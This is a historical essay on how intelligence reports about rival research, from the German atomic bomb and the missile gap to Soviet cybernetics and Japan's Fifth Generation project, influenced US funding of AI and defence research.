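# How military interest in foreign AI and AGI research has shaped government funding

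## How news of a rival's research can lead a government to spend

Governments have paid for much of the world's research on artificial intelligence (AI), and officials asking for the money have often pointed to reports of what a foreign rival was building. For the United States, that rival was the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s, Japan in the 1980s, and China from the late 2010s. In recent years, the argument has focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes AGI more loosely as AI with human-level cognitive abilities.

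Much of the American money has passed through ARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research. The department founded it in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, and renamed it DARPA in 1972.

A threat report is any intelligence assessment, commission finding, book or briefing that describes a rival's research as a danger. Threat reports and large research budgets are both common, so a report appearing shortly before a budget is little evidence that it led to the spending. It is harder to show that a report was a trigger, meaning that without it the government would have spent less, later or not at all.

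### From report to budget

The path usually has five steps. It begins with a signal from abroad, such as a rocket launch, a halt in uranium sales or a boast by a head of government. Someone then has to interpret the signal, because a launch shows that a rocket works but not how many the rival will build. An advocate inside government or science presents the interpretation to a decision-maker, typically a president or minister. The last step is the appropriation, the legal grant of money, which Congress must vote on in the United States.

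News of a rival's research can fail to lead to spending at any stage. Officials sometimes ignore the signals, presidents sometimes turn advocates away, and a president's approval may produce a committee and very little money. Each time the news is passed on, people with a stake in the outcome also have a chance to make the message more forceful.

Nobody can rerun the past without the report, but four tests narrow down whether it was a trigger:

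- Does the rival appear in the decision documents? Letters, minutes and budget messages from the time count for more than later speeches and memoirs, since an official who already wants a programme has every reason to cite a foreign danger in public.
- Does the timing fit? The report has to reach the decision-maker before the decision, and a delay of years leaves room for other causes.
- Was it new money? Funds added to existing budgets count. Old programmes under a new name do not, and neither does private investment that officials announce.
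- Would other causes have been enough? A war, an election, a lobbying contractor or a technical breakthrough might have produced the same spending.

Decision-makers act on what they believe at the time, so a report of a rival's research leads them to spend only if they believe it, and a false report can release as much money as a true one. The report's accuracy does affect whether the money met a real need, but the evidence on that tends to arrive years later.

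Nuclear history is a good case for trying out the tests, because the archives are largely open and people who argue about AI already use the comparison. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it. She lists several policy ideas with nuclear models, including a government-led AI effort akin to the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the atomic bomb. The critics she cites point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private actors do much of the research and that outsiders find it hard to detect. Missile launchers are easier to detect because they show up in photographs.

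### The fear of a German atomic bomb

In December 1938 the radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium nuclei in their Berlin laboratory. Physicists soon realised that a chain reaction of such splittings might make a bomb, and several who had fled fascist Europe for the United States worried that Germany would build one first. One of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939. The letter contained little foreign intelligence. Einstein (1939) told the president that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official had a post at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium work.

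Scientists had already approached the Army and Navy without success, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt, took their case to the president on 11 October. He added his own comments on the danger of this research in German hands (Library of Congress, 2020). Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the funds, but he was persuaded over breakfast the next morning, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*. A Uranium Committee met on 21 October. The government provided the first money in February 1940, when it gave $6,000 for chain-reaction experiments by Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University.

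The letter seems to have triggered that first decision. The decision came soon after it, and the armed services' earlier refusal suggests that nothing else was about to produce a committee. The written record is less clear. Einstein wrote about Germany, but Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, did not mention it and referred only to the "possibilities" of uranium. A later official history, Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, attributes his approval to the belief that the country could not risk Hitler alone having such bombs. The money was also not clearly new, since Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, describes it as a transfer from the Army and Navy.

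Large sums took another two years, and fear of Germany alone was not enough to secure them. In June 1940, with France about to fall, Roosevelt took less than ten minutes to approve a new committee on defence research under the science administrator Vannevar Bush. This gave uranium research an advocate with direct access to the president. In 1941 the physicist Karl Compton warned Bush that Germany was undoubtedly making progress, and Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. The reviewers told him in May that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945, and in July a second panel could not promise any immediate applications. Gosling writes that Bush found both reports disappointing.

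Days later he received a draft from the MAUD Committee, a British group studying whether a bomb was feasible. Its members wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief" (reproduced in Ptak, 2008). They now estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. This was an ally's finding that a bomb would work, not a report that an enemy was building one. Still, it added to the older fear of an enemy bomb, because a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had been working on uranium since spring 1940.

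Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, and to go no further without permission. In November a third academy panel estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a month later. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (March 1942), Bush reported that he had expedited the work in every way possible and that the small group in charge of policy had discussed funds. Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence".

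The Nuclear Museum calls Einstein's letter vital, which seems right for the start of the work. The MAUD calculations and American entry into the war explain more of the work's scale than the letter does.

German scientists did pursue fission research, but their government never developed a coherent strategy for it. Gosling judges that Germany was little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies did not learn how far behind the Germans were until 1944, through the Alsos mission, their investigation of German atomic science, and the American project continued anyway. By 1945 Szilard was worried that the United States would use its own bomb, and he drafted a petition for the project's scientists to sign.

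### The missile gap, 1957–1961

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* defines the "missile gap" as a growing belief in the West that the Soviet Union was getting intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sooner, in greater numbers and with more capability than the United States. Real signals fed this belief, including Moscow's announcement of a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and its launch of Sputnik that October. In November, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961.

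Analysts had previously forecast about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, until CIA economists worked out from the tail numbers on photographed planes that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Air Force intelligence then essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. His chapter is reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode.

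There was also a confusion about what the numbers meant. Analysts were projecting how many missiles the Soviets could deploy, and the public took this as a forecast of how many they would, a mix-up that the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* puts at the centre of the affair. Estimates of probable deployment came only in early 1960, and even these were far too high. Bird and Bird reprint an internal CIA history that sets them beside the later count of Soviet launchers:

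| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast of the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

Some of the people interpreting the evidence on Soviet missiles also had a stake in US missile spending. The Air Force wanted a large missile force and generally gave the highest estimates of the Soviet one. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, used the same data to estimate about 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. In August 1958 they took the complaint to Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, whose staff checked again and still found only six tests. Lanphier objected that no country could field hundreds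 of missiles so soon after six tests. He was right that either the count or the forecast had to be wrong, but the error was in the forecast.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that officials withheld the facts about it from him until he became president. Dwight Eisenhower, then president, was harder to persuade that the gap existed. He had an aide find out what had happened to the vanished bomber gap, and he felt secure in resisting claims of a new one.

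Bird and Bird credit the Soviet successes of 1957 with starting or speeding up the funding of about a dozen strategic attack programmes. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* of March 1961, Kennedy asked for $650 million in extra spending for the coming fiscal year. He wanted ten more Polaris missile submarines, for a total of 29, and double the production capacity for Minuteman, a land-based ICBM.

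Kennedy's request was new money, on top of the January budget, but the other tests give weaker evidence that the missile gap prompted it. In his proposals for Polaris and Minuteman, Kennedy named no country. He wrote of "great uncertainties as to the future capabilities of others" and of buying insurance. He said that deterrence did not depend on a simple comparison of missile numbers, though he noted that the United States had not led the world in missile strength. The timing also weakens the case, because the official account of a gap had begun to break down by February. There were other causes too. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), a draft talking paper, said that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis "but they did not cause it", and gave more weight to the impression made by the Soviet surge itself. That view is convenient for an agency that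 helped write the estimates, but it is hard to dismiss, because Sputnik was alarming even without intelligence analysis. Wohlstetter (1974), a nuclear strategist, added that American strategic budgets fell from a high plateau after 1961. The gap probably hastened some missile programmes, but there is little evidence that it raised strategic spending for long.

Satellite photographs showed that the United States had been ahead in deployed ICBMs all along. In August 1960 the first fully successful flight of the secret Corona reconnaissance programme yielded more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Over the following year, better coverage showed that suspected launch sites were something else or barely begun. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel working for Western intelligence, called the missile gap a hoax. On 21 September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut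 their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too many. The Kennedy administration nonetheless kept its missile programme, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara described as a hedge against what the Soviets might build later.

### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

American forecasters had also erred in the other direction, by underestimating a rival's progress. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1950 only "remotely possible", according to the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by the Atomic Archive. By the CIA's account, they repeated the forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union exploded a bomb. The National Security Archive reports that they repeated it again after the test, three days before President Harry Truman announced the explosion.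 Soviet secrecy was part of the reason, but CIA analysts had also failed to consider material their own colleagues had collected, including details of the production in Germany of a metal used to process uranium. Anyone setting a budget by the forecasts would have expected the bomb almost four years later than it came.

Analysts disagree about whether governments more often overestimate or underestimate their rivals. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks treats the missile gap as an early example in a long line of imagined gaps. Wohlstetter called it a myth that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet deployments. He argued that after some three years of expecting a gap, it underestimated them for far longer. He was hardly neutral, having warned in the 1950s that a Soviet first strike could cripple the American bomber force.

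Errors that overstate a threat can feed a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even if neither side has hostile aims, and a false report of a threat may help create a real one. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union had a handful of ICBMs and faced a fast-growing American force. The Soviet force then grew as well, but the American build-up cannot fully explain this, because Soviet engineers were already testing their next ICBM before Kennedy sent his request to Congress.

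## Machine translation, Sputnik and Soviet cybernetics, 1954–1974

During the years of the missile gap, American officials also worried about Soviet science more broadly. The Soviet Union was publishing more and more research in Russian, which most American scientists could not read, and several agencies hoped that computers would translate it. Their grants made machine translation one of the first fields now considered part of AI to receive large sums from the US government.

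### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated Russian sentences into English for journalists. The woman at the keyboard knew no Russian. Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had proposed the experiment to IBM. He had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the Second World War and had worked for the forerunner of the CIA. Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the program had a vocabulary of only 250 word stems and endings and applied six rules.

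Each dictionary entry carried code numbers that triggered one of the rules. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can begin the word for "angle" or the word for "coal". A rule directed the program to the next entry, the word's ending, where *-a* selected "angle" and *-ya* selected "coal". Another rule reversed the order of two words, so that the Russian for "general major" came out as "major general". The program did not identify nouns, verbs or phrases. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative. Most were about chemistry, and Hutchins (2004) concludes that with a bigger dictionary the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same pattern. The team had written dictionary entries specially for the sentences on other topics, which the newspapers preferred to quote.

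The reporters mentioned the tiny vocabulary, but many also repeated Dostert's forecast that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

Soviet researchers saw the reports too. They had just finished a new computer, the BESM, and by early 1956 they had a prototype translation system that followed the American design in many respects. In June 1956 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Dostert's group at Georgetown its first official grant. Hutchins writes that Soviet interest seemed at the time to have prompted the grant. If so, the American demonstration had set off a Soviet programme that then helped the demonstrators get funding.

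Hutchins adds that the funds really came from the CIA, which is mostly right. The accounts in the National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research* show that the CIA supplied $65,000 of the $100,000 and the NSF supplied the rest.

The timing makes it doubtful that the Soviet prototype was a trigger. In *Machine Translation*, a statement to Congress on behalf of the CIA, Borel (1960) dated the agency's interest to 1951. The CIA approached the NSF about Dostert's proposals in early 1955, a year before the prototype was ready. The Defense Department was interested then but would not pay. In February 1956, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, argued in a letter to the NSF that national security would benefit from having Soviet scientific literature in English soon after publication.

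That argument rested on Soviet science as a whole and would have held even if no Soviet researcher had worked on translation. *The Dostoevsky Machine in Georgetown*, a history of the project, describes machine translation as partly an answer to a perceived crisis over the massive expansion of Soviet science. The Soviets did publish far more than Americans could read. The CIA put the available Russian scientific and technical literature at about 780 million words a year, according to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960). Borel said that human translators were translating about 53 million.

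Officials used the Soviet translation programme as a minor part of their case. Borel gave Congress seven reasons for the research, including speed, consistency and the rising volume of publications, but Soviet progress in machine translation was not among them. He discussed it later, as a subject that people always asked about. He said that the Soviet programme "considerably exceeds our own in scope and size", but that a shortage of computer time was holding it back.

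Sputnik probably did more to raise the sums. The NSF's own grants for machine translation, added up from the National Academies' list, totalled about $121,000 in 1957, $432,000 in 1958 and more than $620,000 in 1959. Air Force spending rose from $800,000 in fiscal year 1958 to $1.5 million the year after. In September 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, its main response to Sputnik in education, which directed the NSF to develop better ways of making scientific information available, including mechanised ones. The timing of this new money suggests that Sputnik could have been a cause, although both budgets had been growing before the launch. By fiscal 1962 Air Force spending had fallen to $561,000 a year.

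The US government spent $19.8 million on machine translation research up to 1965. The Defense Department paid $11.9 million, the NSF $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. According to the National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, the total was more than the government spent on translation itself in a year.

By 1963 the three agencies wanted outside advice, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of one. When the Georgetown group tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, it needed people to correct the output, and this took slightly longer and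 cost more than ordinary translation. In a test with physics papers, readers of uncorrected machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

ALPAC also found "no emergency in the field of translation". About 500 translators were looking for work through the government employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. A scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. The committee still wanted the government to support research on language and computers. Its chairman suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for basic science, excluding work aimed at immediate practical use.

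Hutchins (1996) says the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years. Some funding had ended earlier, when the CIA's last grant to Georgetown ran out in March 1963. Soviet scientists were still publishing in Russian, so the original reason for the spending remained, but the agencies had lost confidence that computers could translate their work.

### Sputnik and the founding of ARPA

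Sputnik had a more lasting effect on AI through ARPA. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy proposed the agency within weeks of the launch, and the department set it up the following February. Rivalry between the armed services over missiles and satellites was another reason to create it, but the department probably would not have done so as quickly without the Soviet success. ARPA's first budget was hundreds of millions of dollars, though much of this was not new money, because the agency took over space projects that the services had already begun.

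The agency had no AI programme at first. After losing most of its space work to the armed services and to NASA, which Congress created later in 1958, it turned to subjects such as missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. In 1961 the Defense Department also assigned it research on command and control, the means by which commanders receive information and send orders. The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which became the main early funder of American AI research, grew out of that assignment in 1962.

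Sputnik therefore helped make later AI funding possible, even though it revealed nothing about Soviet computers. It led the Defense Department to create an agency with a broad charter and few fixed commitments, whose managers could fund a new subject without first persuading the Army, Navy or Air Force to support it.

### The cybernetics scare

IPTO opened in the same year that reports of a Soviet computing programme reached the White House. The reports concerned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded with a 1948 book. In *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), the historian Slava Gerovitch reconstructs the episode from archives and memoirs.

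Under Stalin, the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as a pseudo-science. After his death, scientists revived it, and many hoped to use it to free their fields from official dogma. In October 1961, in time for a Communist Party congress, the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. The book described the whole economy as a system of feedback loops. It proposed regional computer centres to collect and process economic data, and a national network to join the centres into a single automated system for running the economy. The congress then adopted a party programme that promised to use computers widely in industry, planning and management.

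An American reviewer of the volume suggested that Khrushchev's threat to "bury" the West might have referred partly to cybernetics. The CIA set up a special branch to study it. Its analysts warned that automated production might let the Soviet Union disrupt world markets. Senior research staff had reported in August 1961 that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic methods to "the shaping of society as a whole".

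John Ford, who headed the CIA's task force on Soviet cybernetics, took these warnings to senior members of the Kennedy administration. On the evening of 15 October 1962, he gave an informal talk at the house of Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, to an audience that included Attorney General Robert Kennedy. He described a serious threat to the United States and Western society. The talk ended early when news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba.

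Official interest continued despite the crisis. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to the president. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position. He said the communist countries had a joint programme to decide the contest with the West through cybernetics, and the United States had none. On 20 October Schlesinger told Robert Kennedy that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage. He warned that by 1970 it might have whole groups of industries under the control of self-teaching computers. He concluded that if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished".

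Some people who looked at the evidence were not alarmed. On 1 November the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote to Walter Heller, the president's chief economic adviser, that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research American corporations were already doing. He added that the Soviets were collecting enormous amounts of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to use it well.

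Schlesinger nonetheless raised the matter with President Kennedy that month. On 28 November the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel to compare American and Soviet work and consider "what this means for the future". Wiesner was well placed to judge, having headed electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and regarding Wiener as his mentor. His panel met several times in 1963 under Walter Rosenblith, an MIT biophysicist. Its members included Arrow, the psychologist George Miller, the computer scientist Willis Ware and John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC.

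Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, also took part in the panel's work. He later recalled that the CIA had sent the president a thick report about a Soviet plot to conquer the world with cybernetics. He wrote that if the panel had called the danger genuine, American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years. Instead, he wrote, "we reported that the CIA document was a fairy story".

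Simon published this in 1991, nearly thirty years after the event, and it shows him and his colleagues in a good light. He also remembered the panel reporting back, whereas Gerovitch writes that Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 and Wiesner's resignation ended the study. Other evidence supports the verdict, though. Arrow's letter dates from the time, and Wiesner thought the notion of a "cybernetics gap" ridiculous. A champagne-bottling plant was the only modern automated plant Wiesner could find when he visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see for himself.

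The scare had gone through the first four steps on the path from report to budget. The Soviet publications contained a real signal, Ford had interpreted it, Schlesinger had argued the case and President Kennedy had acted. It stopped there because Kennedy handed the question to people who understood the technology, and they did not believe the report, although several worked in fields that stood to gain from it.

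### What the CIA reported and what was there

The CIA kept issuing warnings after the panel finished. In February 1964 it sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred officials in the Defense Department, the State Department, NASA and elsewhere, followed by more reports in 1965 and 1966. Gerovitch compares these reports with conditions at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, which the Soviet government founded in 1963 to design the computerised system of economic management.

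| CIA report | What the CIA reported | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| February 1964 | Architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the system's Moscow centre, on a chosen site | The institute had a few crowded rooms and no computer; it got its own building in the mid-1970s |
| January 1965 | Regional groups of computer centres would be linked by 1967 | Most "centres" had one machine and no connection to a network |
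| October 1966 | 350 computer centres might become part of a national network | The institute got its first computer in 1967 and put it in a local high school |

That first computer was slow and unreliable, so the institute connected it to a better one at its Leningrad branch, and the two formed the institute's first network. In 1968 all of Lithuania had nine computers.

The figure of 350 comes from the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) and is the number of computer centres that analysts had identified by December 1965, up from 240 a year earlier. The analysts wrote only that these centres "might become nodes" if someone eventually tied them together, and they said in their summary that the Soviets were still at an early stage. They also expected that the best new Soviet computer would not lead to widely available machines for some years. The report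 nevertheless wrongly described the network as under construction and destined to become the "nervous system" of the Soviet government.

In Gerovitch's view, the CIA mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists for government policy. Its analysts relied heavily on publications by those scientists, who were campaigning for a reform they had not yet won.

The same weakness affects an assessment of Soviet AI from July 1964. In *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, CIA (1964) judged that Soviet research was about as advanced as American research and would probably progress as fast or faster. It considered significant theoretical results "highly probable" within five years and thought Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment when the theories were ready. The analysts had worked chiefly from open Soviet literature, which was plentiful and included reports of a June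 1962 conference in Moscow where about 1,000 specialists discussed the philosophy of cybernetics. The liveliest topic was whether a machine could think. The neurophysiologist P. K. Anokhin argued that a machine could only solve problems people set for it, using methods people put into it. V. M. Glushkov, a leading Ukrainian cybernetician, replied that machines could already pose some subsidiary problems for themselves.

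The analysts took this freedom of discussion as a sign of how much the regime valued AI, but scientists could equally have been making the most of the political thaw. Information also came from American researchers. Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, visited Soviet institutes in the summer of 1960 and published an account of their work on cybernetics, AI and machine translation.

The CIA had a reasonable case on theory, because Soviet mathematicians were strong in pattern recognition, the sorting of inputs such as letters or sounds into classes. The 1966 report called the method of potential functions, which M. A. Aizerman and two colleagues had developed, probably the major Soviet mathematical contribution to teaching machines to classify. Western researchers built on that work decades later in what they called kernel methods. The forecast about equipment was much less sound, because Soviet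 researchers were desperately short of computers.

The network also lacked political and financial support. Computerised planning would have taken power from officials at every level of the economic bureaucracy, and they delayed the reform with reviews and reorganisations until it stopped. Kurek, in *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, writes that each economic ministry built a separate computer system to protect its own position. In the mid-1960s the institute's economists asked the Ministry of Defence to open the network it was building to civilian use. The ministry answered that it was getting all the money it asked for and the economists were getting none, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any. The institute soon dropped the network from its research and concentrated on mathematical models.

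### ARPA's money for AI

American AI research did become much better funded in 1963, within months of Schlesinger's warning. ARPA began funding Project MAC at MIT, providing about $2 million for the first year. The project was mainly for developing time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, but it also supported MIT's AI group. "It was heaven," recalled Marvin Minsky, one of the group's leaders. There was so much money that for several years he never had to choose between projects. John McCarthy's AI laboratory at Stanford also relied mainly on the Defense Department. According to *The computer got it wrong* (Searson, 2022), McCarthy sometimes described the money as coming with no strings attached.

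The order of events suggests that the cybernetics scare probably did not produce this money. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran IPTO and backed Project MAC, arrived at ARPA at the beginning of October 1962, two weeks before Ford's talk at McNamara's house and nearly two months before the president asked for a panel. The command-and-control programme he took over had begun a year before he arrived.

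Licklider's reasons do not point to Soviet cybernetics either. Most computers then worked by batch processing, in which users submitted a job and came back later for the result. Licklider thought it "ridiculous" to run command-and-control systems that way, since a commander in a crisis would need answers at once. He told Pentagon officials at every opportunity that the mission was interactive computing. This account comes from a 1988 interview, which would be weak evidence alone, but he had published the main idea in 1960. "Man-Computer Symbiosis" described people working directly with shared computers, and a network connecting "thinking centers".

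This was new money for the laboratories, on a scale they had not had before. It was less clearly new for ARPA, because IPTO was already responsible for computing research and Licklider had considerable freedom in choosing what to support. More immediate causes were also enough to explain the funding. Time-sharing had recently become practical, the armed forces had a real problem with command and control, and ARPA had hired Licklider, who had a plan for both. The Cuban crisis must have strengthened the military case.

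The best argument that the scare had some influence rests on Licklider's personal connections. He had attended Wiener's lectures and worked closely with Miller and Rosenblith, who both served on the cybernetics panel. He also headed a panel on scientific communication for Wiesner and divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's office, so he almost certainly knew about the alarm over Soviet cybernetics. Gerovitch believes that the scare helped draw American science administrators' attention to the interaction of people and machines. That is plausible, but he cites no ARPA document that connects the scare to a grant. The scare probably made some officials more receptive to what Licklider was already doing, but there is no good evidence that it prompted his work.

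Gerovitch also thinks that the scare made it harder to get federal money for research called cybernetics, because it associated the field with communism when Wiener had already attracted suspicion by refusing military work after Hiroshima. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster remembered officials wanting to chase the field out as fast as they could. "It was not suppressed, but they neglected it," he said. He was an interested party, and the field had other problems. AI researchers had begun to break away at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College over a technical disagreement. As Searson recounts, they wanted to program computers to manipulate symbols, while cyberneticians preferred to model the brain with continuous signals. By the time Ford gave his talk, researchers who wanted to build intelligent machines could already do so without calling their work cybernetics.

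Some military officers continued to worry about the Soviet programme. The commander of the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division wrote in 1967 that unless Americans understood these trends, a computerised command centre in Moscow might impose its system on them. His division was responsible for studying foreign weapons and science, and also ran the machine translation service that ALPAC had just criticised.

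### The Mansfield Amendment and the cuts of the early 1970s

ARPA could fund AI generously as long as military needs were defined loosely. Licklider could support general computer research because better computers would obviously be useful to commanders at some point. The Vietnam War made this approach harder to defend. Students and some faculty at Stanford protested against the university's military contracts, which McCarthy continued to support. In the Senate, the Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield, argued that civilian agencies such as the NSF should pay for basic research.

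In 1969 Congress adopted Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment to the law that authorised military research for fiscal year 1970. It barred the Defense Department from paying for any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. A year later Congress relaxed the rule to allow projects that the defense secretary thought had a potential relationship to a military function.

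ARPA kept funding AI after the amendment, which set no limit on AI spending, but its managers became more careful about what they supported and how they justified it. In 1971 the agency began a five-year programme on speech understanding that cost about $15 million. Earlier grants had let laboratories follow their own interests, but ARPA set this programme a target from the start, which was to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. A team at Carnegie Mellon University met that target in 1976, but ARPA declined to fund the follow-up the researchers had hoped for. The agency had also declined to continue work on Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could plan its own movements, and the project ended in 1972. By 1974 money for open-ended AI research was hard to find.

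The demand for military relevance thus changed the kind of AI research that ARPA would fund, and it seems to have reduced the total as well. The amendment's share of the reduction is uncertain. The worst funding shortages came several years after Congress had relaxed the rule, and by then AI researchers had missed many of their own forecasts, as machine translation researchers had before 1966. ARPA's managers might have cut open-ended work for that reason alone.

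Fear of Soviet research did little to protect American AI funding. The Soviet Union was still the main adversary, and only a few years earlier the CIA had rated its AI work level with America's, but ARPA's managers now had to show what a project would do for American forces. After that, no foreign AI programme was a prominent argument for more funding until Japan's in the early 1980s.

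## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Strategic Computing Initiative, 1981–1993

At a Tokyo conference in October 1981, Japanese researchers and officials presented a ten-year plan for computers that would reason with stored knowledge. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) sponsored the work, which became known as the Fifth Generation project. Japan was an American ally, so the threat to the United States was mainly commercial, but the project soon became an argument for military spending. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, an attempt to build intelligent machines.

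### What Japan announced

The name "Fifth Generation" came from classifying computers by their components. The first four generations used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips, and the Japanese planners wanted the fifth to process knowledge instead of plain data. They had spent 1979 to 1981 on a preliminary study, according to JIPDEC (1993), a Japanese computing foundation. In 1982 the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo to run the project, with engineers on loan from the big computer companies. Kazuhiro Fuchi, from a government laboratory, led it.

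ICOT based the project on logic programming. In most programming languages, the programmer spells out the steps the computer should take, but in a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer supplies facts and rules, and the computer searches for answers that follow from them. If the programmer states that Mary is Tom's parent, that Tom is Ann's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can infer that Mary is Ann's grandparent. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* described this kind of inference from stored knowledge as the core function of future computing.

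A conventional computer needs 100 to 1,000 instructions to make one logical inference, and a hard problem may require a huge number of inferences. Many of these can run at the same time, so ICOT planned "parallel inference machines" with large numbers of processors working together. Slides attached to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983), a memo to American intelligence agencies, list the targets. The fastest machines would make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, compared with about 10,000 for existing machines. A translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words would be 90 percent accurate and cost at most 30 percent as much as human translators.

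Ishikawa (1993) reports in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* that the project eventually cost ¥54.15 billion and employed about 100 young engineers. He converts the cost to $417 million, which implies a rate of 130 yen to the dollar. The yen was much weaker when the project started, so the same sum was worth fewer dollars at early-1980s exchange rates.

### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning

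The best-known American account of the project was *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum had reported on Soviet computing institutes in 1960 and was by now a leading developer of expert systems at Stanford. These programs store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and companies had begun to pay for them.

The book's main claims were that expert systems and similar programs would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would be in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete with Japan. *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019) quotes its warning that the result would be "a mortal economic wound" if the American computer industry defaulted. In June 1983 Feigenbaum took this message to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, telling members that "the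 era of reasoning machines is inevitable".

Feigenbaum knew the Japanese project well and had visited it, but he also stood to gain from an American response. DARPA had long supported his research, and he recommended it as one of the bodies that could meet the challenge. He had co-founded two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, that later won Strategic Computing contracts. His papers at Stanford include a draft of the agency's plan, *DARPA Program in Strategic Computing and Survivability* (1983), dated two months before he testified. He may therefore have known DARPA's plans when he told Congress that the country needed a programme, although the catalogue does not record when he received the draft.

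John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, had also visited ICOT but was much less alarmed. *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (McCarthy, October 1983) described a group of about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, on three-year loans from their companies. The group was a tiny part of Japan's computer research. It held open conferences in English and welcomed foreign visitors, so its work was hardly secret.

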